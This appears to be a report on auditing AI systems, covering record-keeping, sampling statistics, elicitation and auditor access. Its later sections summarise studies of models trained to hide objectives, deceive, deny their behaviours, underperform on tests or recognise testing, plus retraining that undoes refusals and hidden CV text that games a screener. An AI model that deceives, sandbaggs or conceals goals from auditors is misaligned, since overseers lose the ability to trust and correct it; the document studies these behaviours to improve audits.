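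Records made at the time are more reliable because memory fades and people tidy up their accounts afterwards. IAASA warns that auditors' own notes are likely to be less accurate if written up later, and there is no reason to think engineers' notes are different. A record reconstructed later is still useful, but the auditor should treat it as a claim about what happened and look for other evidence to support it. Dates in files can also be false. One defence is to use tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes.

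A name on a record gives the auditor someone to question. Names also show whether different people ran and approved a test, which a shared login would hide.

Companies probably fail most easily on completeness, so an auditor needs a list of releases from another source. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor obtains an inventory of all models that the company developed or changed during the period and compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. The auditor then takes a sample and looks for a bias assessment, among other tests, before each release. The comparison has to come first because a sample represents only the list it came from. If the company instead offers its five best-documented releases, the auditor learns only about those five. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors cannot project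 results from hand-picked items to the rest, even if they picked the items themselves.

Reproducible records let an auditor repeat the company's test, which accountants call reperformance, instead of trusting the company's result. Some AI systems give different answers to the same input, so the record should state how many times the company ran the test and how much the results varied. The company also has to keep the old model and the test data, which takes storage and raises privacy problems if the data includes real people's CVs.

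Retention applies to everything else on the list, because even a perfect record is useless once it has been deleted. Accountants follow strict retention rules. Once they have assembled the final file, they may not discard anything before the retention period ends, and they must record who made any later change, when and why.

A record can lack one of these properties and still be useful. An unsigned test log with the exact model, script and data would let an auditor confirm the result, but not that the manager approved it. An incomplete register is a more serious problem, because an auditor can't use good records for thirty-eight releases to check two others that the company left out.

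### What the EU AI Act asks companies to write down

Article 11 of the AI Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation before they sell a high-risk system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. An auditor could test some of these thoroughly, but others are explanations that an auditor can only read and question.

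| Annex IV content | What an auditor can test | What remains narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, versions and instructions for use | Whether customers run the version described | Whether the stated purpose covers how customers really use it |
| Design and development | Whether the code contains the outside models and tools listed | Reasons for design choices and trade-offs |
| Training data | Sources, dates and number of records, against the stored data | Why the company thought the data suitable |
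| Validation and testing | Dates, signatures, versions and results | Whether these were the right tests |
| Performance and limits | Stated accuracy, overall and for particular groups | Which harms were foreseeable |
| Choice of metrics | Whether the company chose them before testing | The argument that they are appropriate |
| Risk management | Whether staff held the reviews and took the measures described | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
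| Changes to the system | Whether the list matches the release history | Which changes were relevant enough to list |
| Standards and declaration of conformity | Whether the standards listed apply and someone signed the declaration | How other solutions meet the requirements |
| Monitoring after sale | Whether the company collects the data it planned to | Whether the plan would catch a serious fault |

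The entry on testing comes closest to the standard an auditor needs. It requires test logs, test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", the metrics used, and information about the test data. That would cover much of the evidence for the CV-screening company's claim about bias tests.

The narrative parts can still be useful to an auditor. If the company writes that it chose shortlisting rates as its metric because employers mostly interview everyone above the cut-off, the auditor can ask a few employers whether they do.

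A company could have a complete Annex IV file for a test that nobody can repeat, because Annex IV requires information about the test data and its main characteristics, but not the data itself or the model file. A notified body could ask for more, but the CV-screening company assesses itself.

According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, start-ups, other small and medium-sized businesses and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may simplify the Annex IV information, using a form that the Commission is to create. Notified bodies must accept the form, but a private auditor hired by a customer does not have to, and may need the underlying test logs. The *Technical documentation guideline*, which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote for its testing programme, gives more detailed help with contents and retention.

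### Logs, and how long to keep them

The technical documentation mostly describes how the company built and tested the system. An auditor needs logs from the system in use to learn what happened afterwards. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale.

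The Act specifies what each log entry must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, which must at least record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A CV-screening company has to decide for itself what to log. If it records the model version, cut-off and score for every application, an auditor can reconstruct who was shortlisted and why an employer's figures changed in May. Login times and error messages alone would not be enough for this, although the company might argue that recording them met the logging duty.

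Retention periods for documentation and logs differ greatly. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management system records and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the provider's control, so if an employer runs the CV-screening system on its own servers, the auditor may have to ask the employer for them.

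Six months of logs may not be enough for a yearly audit. Suppose that the Act's duties have begun to apply and the auditor arrives in February 2029 to check the company's claim about shortlisting rates during 2028. If the company deletes logs after six months, it will have none from before August 2028. The auditor could not recalculate the yearly ratio and might have to qualify the opinion or disclaim one, even though the company may have followed the retention rule. The bias-test logs should still exist, because Annex IV makes them part of the technical documentation.

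The company could keep its operating logs longer, but these may contain personal data, and data-protection law limits how long it can hold that data. One compromise is to keep the scores, cut-offs and recorded sex of applicants without their names or CVs. An auditor could recalculate the ratio from these records but could not check whether the scores belonged to real applications. The company and the auditor would be wise to agree on this before the year starts.

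### Why model cards seldom meet the test

Most documents that AI companies publish are not written for auditors. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A datasheet, a format from Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled the data. System cards are longer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, often including safety test results.

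All of these can help a reader decide whether to use a model, and they give an auditor claims to check. But a card normally summarizes the evidence, for example in a table of scores, without including the scripts, raw outputs and approvals behind it. The company also chooses which tests to report. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A fuller card would not entirely solve this, since some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential.

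Many cards also leave out information that even an ordinary reader would want. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% had a completed section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, the section an auditor would usually start with.

Developers of general-purpose AI models vary widely in how much they disclose, and the largest do not necessarily disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall is due to the researchers changing some indicators and adding companies. A high score means only that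 a company published the information, and an auditor would still have to check whether it is correct.

Researchers have proposed formats that would serve auditors better. In 2021, Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued for "reviewability", or keeping technical and organisational records of the whole process of automated decision-making, from the decision to commission a system to the investigation of its results. For CV screening, the records would include an employer's decision to raise the cut-off from 60 to 80, which a model card would not show.

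In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" for the reports that auditors produce. Evaluators would state who they are, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information, including conflicts of interest. An audit card would help a buyer interpret an audit, but it cannot improve the company's records.

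It is too early to know how well such proposals work in practice. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the literature and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. That is encouraging, but they have not yet tested whether the requirements improve a real audit.

### Tracing one claim through the records

The CV-screening company claims that it tested every release for bias before customers received it. To check this, an auditor follows a chain of records from the company's policy to the manager's approval:

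1. The policy took effect on 1 January. Before each release, an engineer must run the bias test on a reference set of CVs, and a manager must approve the result. Women's shortlisting rate must be at least 0.80 of men's at a cut-off of 60. These are the auditor's criteria.
2. The release register lists forty releases. The hosting provider's deployment log has forty-one entries, but the extra one is a failed installation, and traffic records confirm that it never reached a customer. The register is complete.
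3. The auditor selects Release 31 at random. Customers received it on 9 October.
4. The test report, dated 3 October, identifies version 8 of the test script. The auditor reads the script and confirms that it calculates the ratio in the policy.
5. The report also identifies version 5 of the reference set, which contains 600 men's and 600 women's CVs. The hash of the stored copy matches the one in the report.
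6. The system shortlisted 240 men (40%) and 204 women (34%), a ratio of 0.85. The auditor runs the test again on the stored model and gets the same numbers.
7. A named manager approved the result on 6 October, three days before the release.

An auditor who stopped there would record a pass. But the test report contains the hash of the tested model, which does not match the hash of the model in the package that customers received. The engineers explain that on 7 October they found some wrongly labelled training data, corrected it and retrained the model. They thought the change was too small to need another test. The chain breaks between approval and release because the company tested and approved one model and shipped another.

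The auditor can run the bias test on the shipped model. Suppose the model shortlists 246 men (41%) and 201 women (33.5%) from the reference set, for a ratio of 0.82. That result is acceptable and may reassure a buyer. But the company claimed to have tested Release 31 before customers received it, and the auditor's test some months later doesn't make that claim true.

One failure in a random pick suggests that there may be others, and comparing hashes is quick, so the auditor checks all forty releases. The hashes match for thirty-four. For two others, the hashes differ only because the engineers had converted the model file to another format, and the scores are identical. In the remaining four, including Release 31, the engineers had retrained the model after the test. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion that names those four releases. If the four had been in use for most of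 the year, an adverse opinion would be easier to justify.

This result might seem unfair, because the company's better records led to a worse opinion. If it had never recorded the hashes, the auditor would have seen forty test reports and forty approvals, all in order. Auditors should therefore treat a missing link as missing evidence. Without hashes or something equivalent, the auditor has no basis for concluding that the tested models were the ones shipped, and should not give a clean opinion on the claim. If auditors accept such gaps, companies will learn not to record the link.

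### The objection that records reward paperwork

Critics have long worried that auditing rewards organisations for looking easy to check. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called an audit "an active process of making things auditable". Staff may then favour work that leaves a good record. The CV-screening company could produce forty perfect reports on office jobs and never find out that its system marks down warehouse applicants over fifty. A smaller rival might spend weeks hunting for such faults, keep poor notes and fail its audit. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, also worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise".

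An auditor cannot give credit for careful work that left no record, because an outsider cannot distinguish a careful company with poor notes from one that did nothing and claims to have been careful. Records good enough for an audit don't have to take much of an engineer's time. A test program can log the model's hash, the data version, the time and the result every time it runs. The long descriptive documents that people complain about take a lot of work to write, and they are often the hardest for an auditor to test.

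A company can keep perfect reports on the wrong test. Documentation cannot show that the company chose the right thing to measure, and a stricter rule on records could make matters worse if it used up the time for thinking about that choice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's, and want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Both would help, but they take the auditor well beyond checking records. An auditor who only checks records can still question the choice of test. The test report for Release 31 identifies the exact set of CVs used, so the auditor can open the set, see that every CV is for an office job, and ask which customers hire for anything else.

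## What can an auditor learn by testing a sample of a system's behaviour?

An auditor can learn from good records what a company did before each release. To learn how the system behaves, the auditor has to run it or study its past decisions, and either method covers only a sample of its behaviour. Statistics can show how strongly the sample supports a claim about the rest, provided the sample resembles the rest. Meeting that condition is usually harder than doing the calculations.

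### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate an impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines this in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to one employer that uses the CV-screening system, and the system shortlists 120 men and 90 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity, and reports how many people the calculation left out because their group was unknown.

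For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An auditor who calculates only the ratio of scoring rates can miss a gap in shortlisting. Suppose 200 of the men and 200 of the women score above the median. The ratio is then 1.00, although the system still shortlists women at three-quarters of the men's rate, because the gap lies higher up the ranking, near the employer's cut-off.

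The law sets no minimum ratio, but people often compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines. City of Urbana's *Adverse-Impact Report* (2016), on police recruitment in the Illinois city, quotes the rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The federal government is now abandoning those guidelines. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their approach was inconsistent with Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). New York's calculation does not depend on the guidelines because it is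 in the city's own rules. An auditor can also still hold the CV-screening company to the four-fifths threshold, because the company chose that threshold itself.

### How certain is a ratio of 0.75?

If the employer only wants to know what happened to these 800 applicants, the ratio is exactly 0.75 and the auditor doesn't need to estimate anything. The company's claim about its past year can also be checked exactly if the auditor has every application. But a buyer usually wants to know how the system tends to treat men and women, including people who haven't applied yet. For that question, the 800 applicants are a sample, and their ratio is partly due to chance.

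A 95% confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. It is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a ratio, statisticians usually work with the logarithm, because its errors are more symmetrical. Its standard error here is

√(1/90 − 1/400 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.120

Multiplying by 1.96, the usual figure for 95% intervals, gives 0.236. Converting back from logarithms gives e^0.236, about 1.27, so the interval runs from 0.75 / 1.27 to 0.75 × 1.27, or about 0.59 to 0.95.

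That range includes 0.80, so the sample can't show whether the system meets the four-fifths threshold. It is fair evidence of some gap between men and women, since the range excludes 1.00. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the range narrows to about 0.70 to 0.81, which still just includes 0.80. The auditor would need about 5,330 applicants of each sex for the upper end to fall below the threshold.

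An auditor would want the whole interval to be above 0.80 to confirm that the ratio is at least that high, or the whole interval to be below it to establish a breach. If the interval includes 0.80, the result is uncertain, and the criteria should determine, before anyone sees the data, which party that uncertainty counts against.

The ratio is much less certain for small groups. In one of DCWP's own worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, the group with the highest selection rate. The women's ratio is 0.79, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had picked one more of them. The same method gives an interval of roughly 0.44 to 1.40, which is so wide that the ratio provides almost no information. In Urbana's figures, 67 of 96 men and 13 of 17 women were selected. The interval for the men's ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.23, even though the ratio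 itself, 0.91, looks reassuring.

The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but in a small sample a group of only a few people can still exceed that share. Another DCWP example has 168 people, so a group of four stays in. Three of those four people score above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate at 75%. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have been 100% and nearly every other group's ratio would have dropped by a quarter. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution with ratios from samples that small. DCWP's rule mentions a "statistically significant bias audit", but the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no specific requirement for significance.

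### Rare failures and the rule of three

The CV-screening company's third claim was that its system never marks anyone down because of ethnicity. Suppose the company instead claims that when two CVs differ only in a name that suggests ethnicity, their scores differ by more than ten points in fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs. The auditor can test this claim on randomly chosen pairs.

Call the true failure rate p. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the auditor sees no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

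(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean tests support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean tests.

One failure does not refute the claim, but it means the auditor needs more tests to support it. If λ is the expected number of failures, n × p, the chance of seeing at most one is about e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74, so the auditor needs about 47,400 tests with only one failure. With two failures, the auditor would need about 63,000 tests.

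The auditor has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose the auditor plans to stop at 30,000 tests if all are clean, but continue to 47,400 if one fails. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.6%. "Anytime-valid" methods avoid this problem with bounds that hold whenever the auditor decides to stop, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to AI audits. These methods generally need more tests than a fixed plan.

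Even a proven failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 500 failures a year if the system screens five million CVs. The rate is also an average over all pairs, so if names from one small community appeared in 1 of every 20,000 pairs, the system could fail every one of those pairs and still meet the claim.

### What breaks the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the auditor draws test inputs from the same mix as real use. A test on thirty thousand pairs of office CVs puts no bound on how the system treats warehouse applicants. The same problem affects bias audits in New York, where an employer that contributes its own data may rely on figures pooled from companies that hire for different jobs. The mix also changes after release, as users adapt and new uses appear. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep estimating the risk of a breach while a system is in use, instead of testing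 it once. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a warning that a manufacturer can design a product to pass a known test, and some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

Tests also have to be independent. An auditor who needs 30,000 pairs might write 300 CVs and make 100 versions of each. If all versions of a CV succeed or fail together, the auditor effectively has 300 tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Usually the results are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians then divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each CV and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, enough for a bound of about 1 in 900.

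Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so a pair that fails 2% of the time will pass a single test 98% of the time. Testing each pair once still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, if the system runs with the same settings as in real use. Testing one pair a thousand times shows how much its results vary, but cannot replace testing a thousand different pairs.

Judging written output is harder to automate than comparing two scores, and auditors increasingly use another language model, known as an LLM judge, to do it. Suppose the CV-screening system also writes a short reason for each score, and a judge finds that 94% of 10,000 reasons fit the CV. The usual interval is 93.5% to 94.5%, but it does not account for the judge's mistakes. People then check 200 of the same reasons. The judge had accepted 188 of these, and the people accept only 176, six percentage points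 fewer. Subtracting that difference from 94% gives a corrected estimate of 88%. If the judge was too lenient on 14 reasons and too strict on two, the interval is about 84% to 92%. It is much wider because most of the uncertainty now comes from the 200 human checks.

This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) applies the method to nine common statistical tests and finds that almost none of the tools for small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty. Checking a few hundred outputs works less well for rare failures, because the sample will probably contain none. The auditor can instead plant known failures and count how many the judge catches. If the judge misses one in five, 30,000 tests in which it flags no failures support an upper bound of 1 in 8,000 on the failure rate.

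A sample of past cases can miss failures that people deliberately look for. If one applicant discovers that a line of hidden text pushes a CV to the top and posts the trick on a forum, a failure that never occurred in last year's CVs may appear in hundreds of this year's. Red-teaming is a better test for such failures, but the auditor can't use it to estimate how often the system will fail in real use. The auditor can report who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they tried and what they found.

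### When a capability test finds nothing

Auditors of frontier models also test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example through better instructions, extra tools or more attempts. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails may still have it, because different elicitation might have brought it out.

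The wording of a prompt can greatly change a test result. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of one OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any retraining. An evaluator who had tried only the plain questions would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

The number of attempts also matters, because a model that solves a task on 2% of attempts will usually fail a single trial but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. After 300 failed attempts, an auditor can use the rule of three to put the success rate below 1%, but only for the instructions and tools tested, and a user may later find better ones. An auditor with access to the weights could also retrain the model on similar tasks.

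The strength of a negative result therefore depends on the effort behind the test, so the report should describe the instructions, tools, attempts, time and money used. Including a few comparable tasks that the model is known to solve also helps, because if the model fails those as well, the fault is probably in the test.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A test can give a precise result and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the quality it is supposed to represent. The CV-screening system agrees with experienced recruiters 87% of the time, and a large enough sample could establish that figure to one decimal place. But the figure only measures how well the system imitates recruiters. If recruiters overlook good candidates who took a career break, a system that imitates them more closely will overlook those candidates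 too.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and about 53% had any evidence of construct validity. Among benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition, as is common for qualities such as "harmlessness".

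Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a particular format, so a model that only gets the layout wrong can look incapable.

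The reviewers' judgements were somewhat uncertain, because two people assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well. Practice may also have improved since 2024. Still, an auditor who borrows a published benchmark should not assume that someone has already checked it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks adapted from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests meant to measure the same quality should rise and fall together, and scores on tests of different qualities should not track each other too closely. For example, a "safety" score that rises and falls with general ability may not be measuring safety.

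### A proposed list of requirements for robustness audits

Many of these precautions appear in the robustness-audit requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from 74 publications. At least 72% of the practitioners they surveyed agreed with each requirement. Agreement was highest, at 88%, that robustness tools should work with a company's existing systems, and lowest that auditors should give priority to the people most exposed to failures.

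This support is weaker than it looks. The team invited 1,720 people it had found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8% replied. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and only a third had taken part in auditing or assessing robustness. The literature search also required terms such as "interview" or "survey", which probably excluded much technical research. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should have a clear scope, because they did not have to pay for it.

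The requirements are most useful where they limit what an auditor may conclude. An auditor who runs fewer tests to save money must narrow the conclusion, and a change to the model, the data or the way people use the system requires a new assessment. Two respondents pointed out a gap, which led to a 44th requirement that auditors identify the outside models and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. If the CV-screening company rents its language model from a supplier that updates it without notice, the model that passed 30,000 tests in March may have been replaced by May.

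## How much access to a model does an auditor need?

An auditor can run almost all the tests in the last section by sending a system inputs and reading its outputs. That is enough to check some claims, but for others the auditor needs to see inside the model or see how the company built it, and companies often refuse. Recent experiments give a rough idea of when such access is worth insisting on.

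### Kinds of access

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last produces a score or a word. The network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate results it calculates for a particular input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how much of the system an auditor can see.

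| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | How the system behaved on the inputs tried and, with a good sample, roughly how often it fails |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as raw scores or one layer's activations | Whether an output fits the calculation behind it |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any test on the internals through the company's servers, without copying the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
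| White-box | The weights, all activations and the ability to retrain the model | Whether stronger attacks or retraining bring out faults that ordinary queries miss |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff | How the company built, tested and runs the system |

Outside-the-box access does not require access to the model. An auditor can learn whether a manager signed off on Release 31 from the CV-screening company's approval records, but not from the model's weights.

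According to Vadlamani and colleagues, third-party auditors whom a company trusts typically get grey-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the model's design, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. They also say the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company passes on the system's real answers and the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

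### The case for depth

Casper and colleagues made the first full case that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. They start from the familiar point that queries can reveal a fault but cannot by themselves rule one out.

An auditor with the weights can search for faults more efficiently. The weights let the auditor calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can then move step by step towards an input that makes the system fail, instead of guessing. This works best on images, because text can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have adapted it to language models. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on freely available models and then tried on the closed ones. This partly weakens the case for giving auditors the weights, because an auditor without them can sometimes use another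 model's weights instead.

Auditors can also use a model's internals to check what information it contains. If an auditor trained a classifier on the CV-screening model's activations and the classifier couldn't predict applicants' ethnicity, that would be stronger evidence for the company's "never" claim than a long run of clean tests, although a better classifier might still succeed. If the classifier did succeed, the auditor would know only that the activations contain the information, and would still have to find out whether it affects the scores.

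Being able to retrain a model matters when auditing it for dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but others have undone this by retraining them on a small number of new examples. An auditor who can retrain the model can check which dangerous capabilities a thief, or a customer allowed to retrain it, could bring back.

An auditor with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produces a behavior. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, which the company could change soon after the audit. Outside-the-box access includes material such as internal test results and training data. The test results show an auditor what the company has already checked, and the training data may explain a bias that queries can only detect.

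Casper and colleagues mostly argued from what each technique makes possible. They did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

### What extra access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared audits at different levels of access to a model. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, starting with the output and moving inward layer by layer. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

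In the fairness experiment, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With the larger probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The CV-screening company's shortlisting ratio is a similar quantity, and an auditor who wants to check it should negotiate for more applications before asking for the weights.

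The second experiment tested whether the probe could detect a developer who cheats. For example, an auditor might submit a woman's CV, and the company might secretly run a similar man's CV and return that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing each substitute input to be close to the real one but produce the opposite prediction.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.00. When the probe saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a prediction such as "shortlisted" looks the same whichever CV produced it.

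More access helped a good deal. On average, the raw score added 0.08. Of the hidden layers (those between input and output), the one nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it keeps details of the CV that later layers discard. Going beyond about 100 queries per model made little difference. However, the simulated developer handed over the substitute input's real activations. Goyal and colleagues expect activations to be harder to fake than a prediction, but they did not test a developer who tries to fake them.

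The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The team used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got the question right.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
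| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data was not quite as useful as access to one hidden layer. Each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average, so the probe needed little more than one. A company that refuses to open its whole model might agree to release the activations of one layer. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and for Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. A legal rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

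With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probe was tested on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new kind, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. Extra transcripts usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of the old ones. This is a serious problem for auditors, who rarely have labelled examples of the deception they are worried about.

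The classifiers in the first two experiments had only five input features and learned from synthetic data, so they differ greatly from commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources. A weak result for black-box access therefore doesn't show that every black-box auditor would fail. However, their contour charts plot the best of the 64 runs as scored on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect a worse result.

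### Auditors in search of a hidden objective

In an experiment published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people who did not know this then audited the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all found the hidden objective. They used interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read, as well as behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

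This is probably the best-known evidence for deep access, but it involves one model and only one team with restricted access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

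With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second AI model write many varied passages of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with tougher training against disclosure.

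One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to expose this bias. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

Auditors may still need access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test access to training data, which may have decided the human game. Their agent also used its tools badly. For example, it often followed false leads from a tool that was meant to make models more honest but led them to admit to faults they did not have. An auditor who receives the weights but has nobody skilled enough to interpret them may have the same problem. In a separate game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough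 to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

The most successful tools in *AuditBench* also required more access than customers usually get. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. Auditors should ask for both abilities in the contract, since the company can provide them with little effort and without revealing any of the weights.

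All these experiments use models with faults that researchers planted, and the planting can distort the results. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. But planting can also damage a model in ways that make a tool perform worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 test models with a hidden decision rule, using a gentler method that did less damage to their general abilities. One interpretability tool improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most, so when a tool fails on a planted fault, the cause may be a damaged test model.

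### Why companies resist, and what they could offer instead

Companies object that deep access puts trade secrets, security and privacy at risk. Someone who copies the weights has the whole model, including any dangerous capabilities. Documents and code can reveal methods that were expensive to develop, and training data may contain personal information. Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

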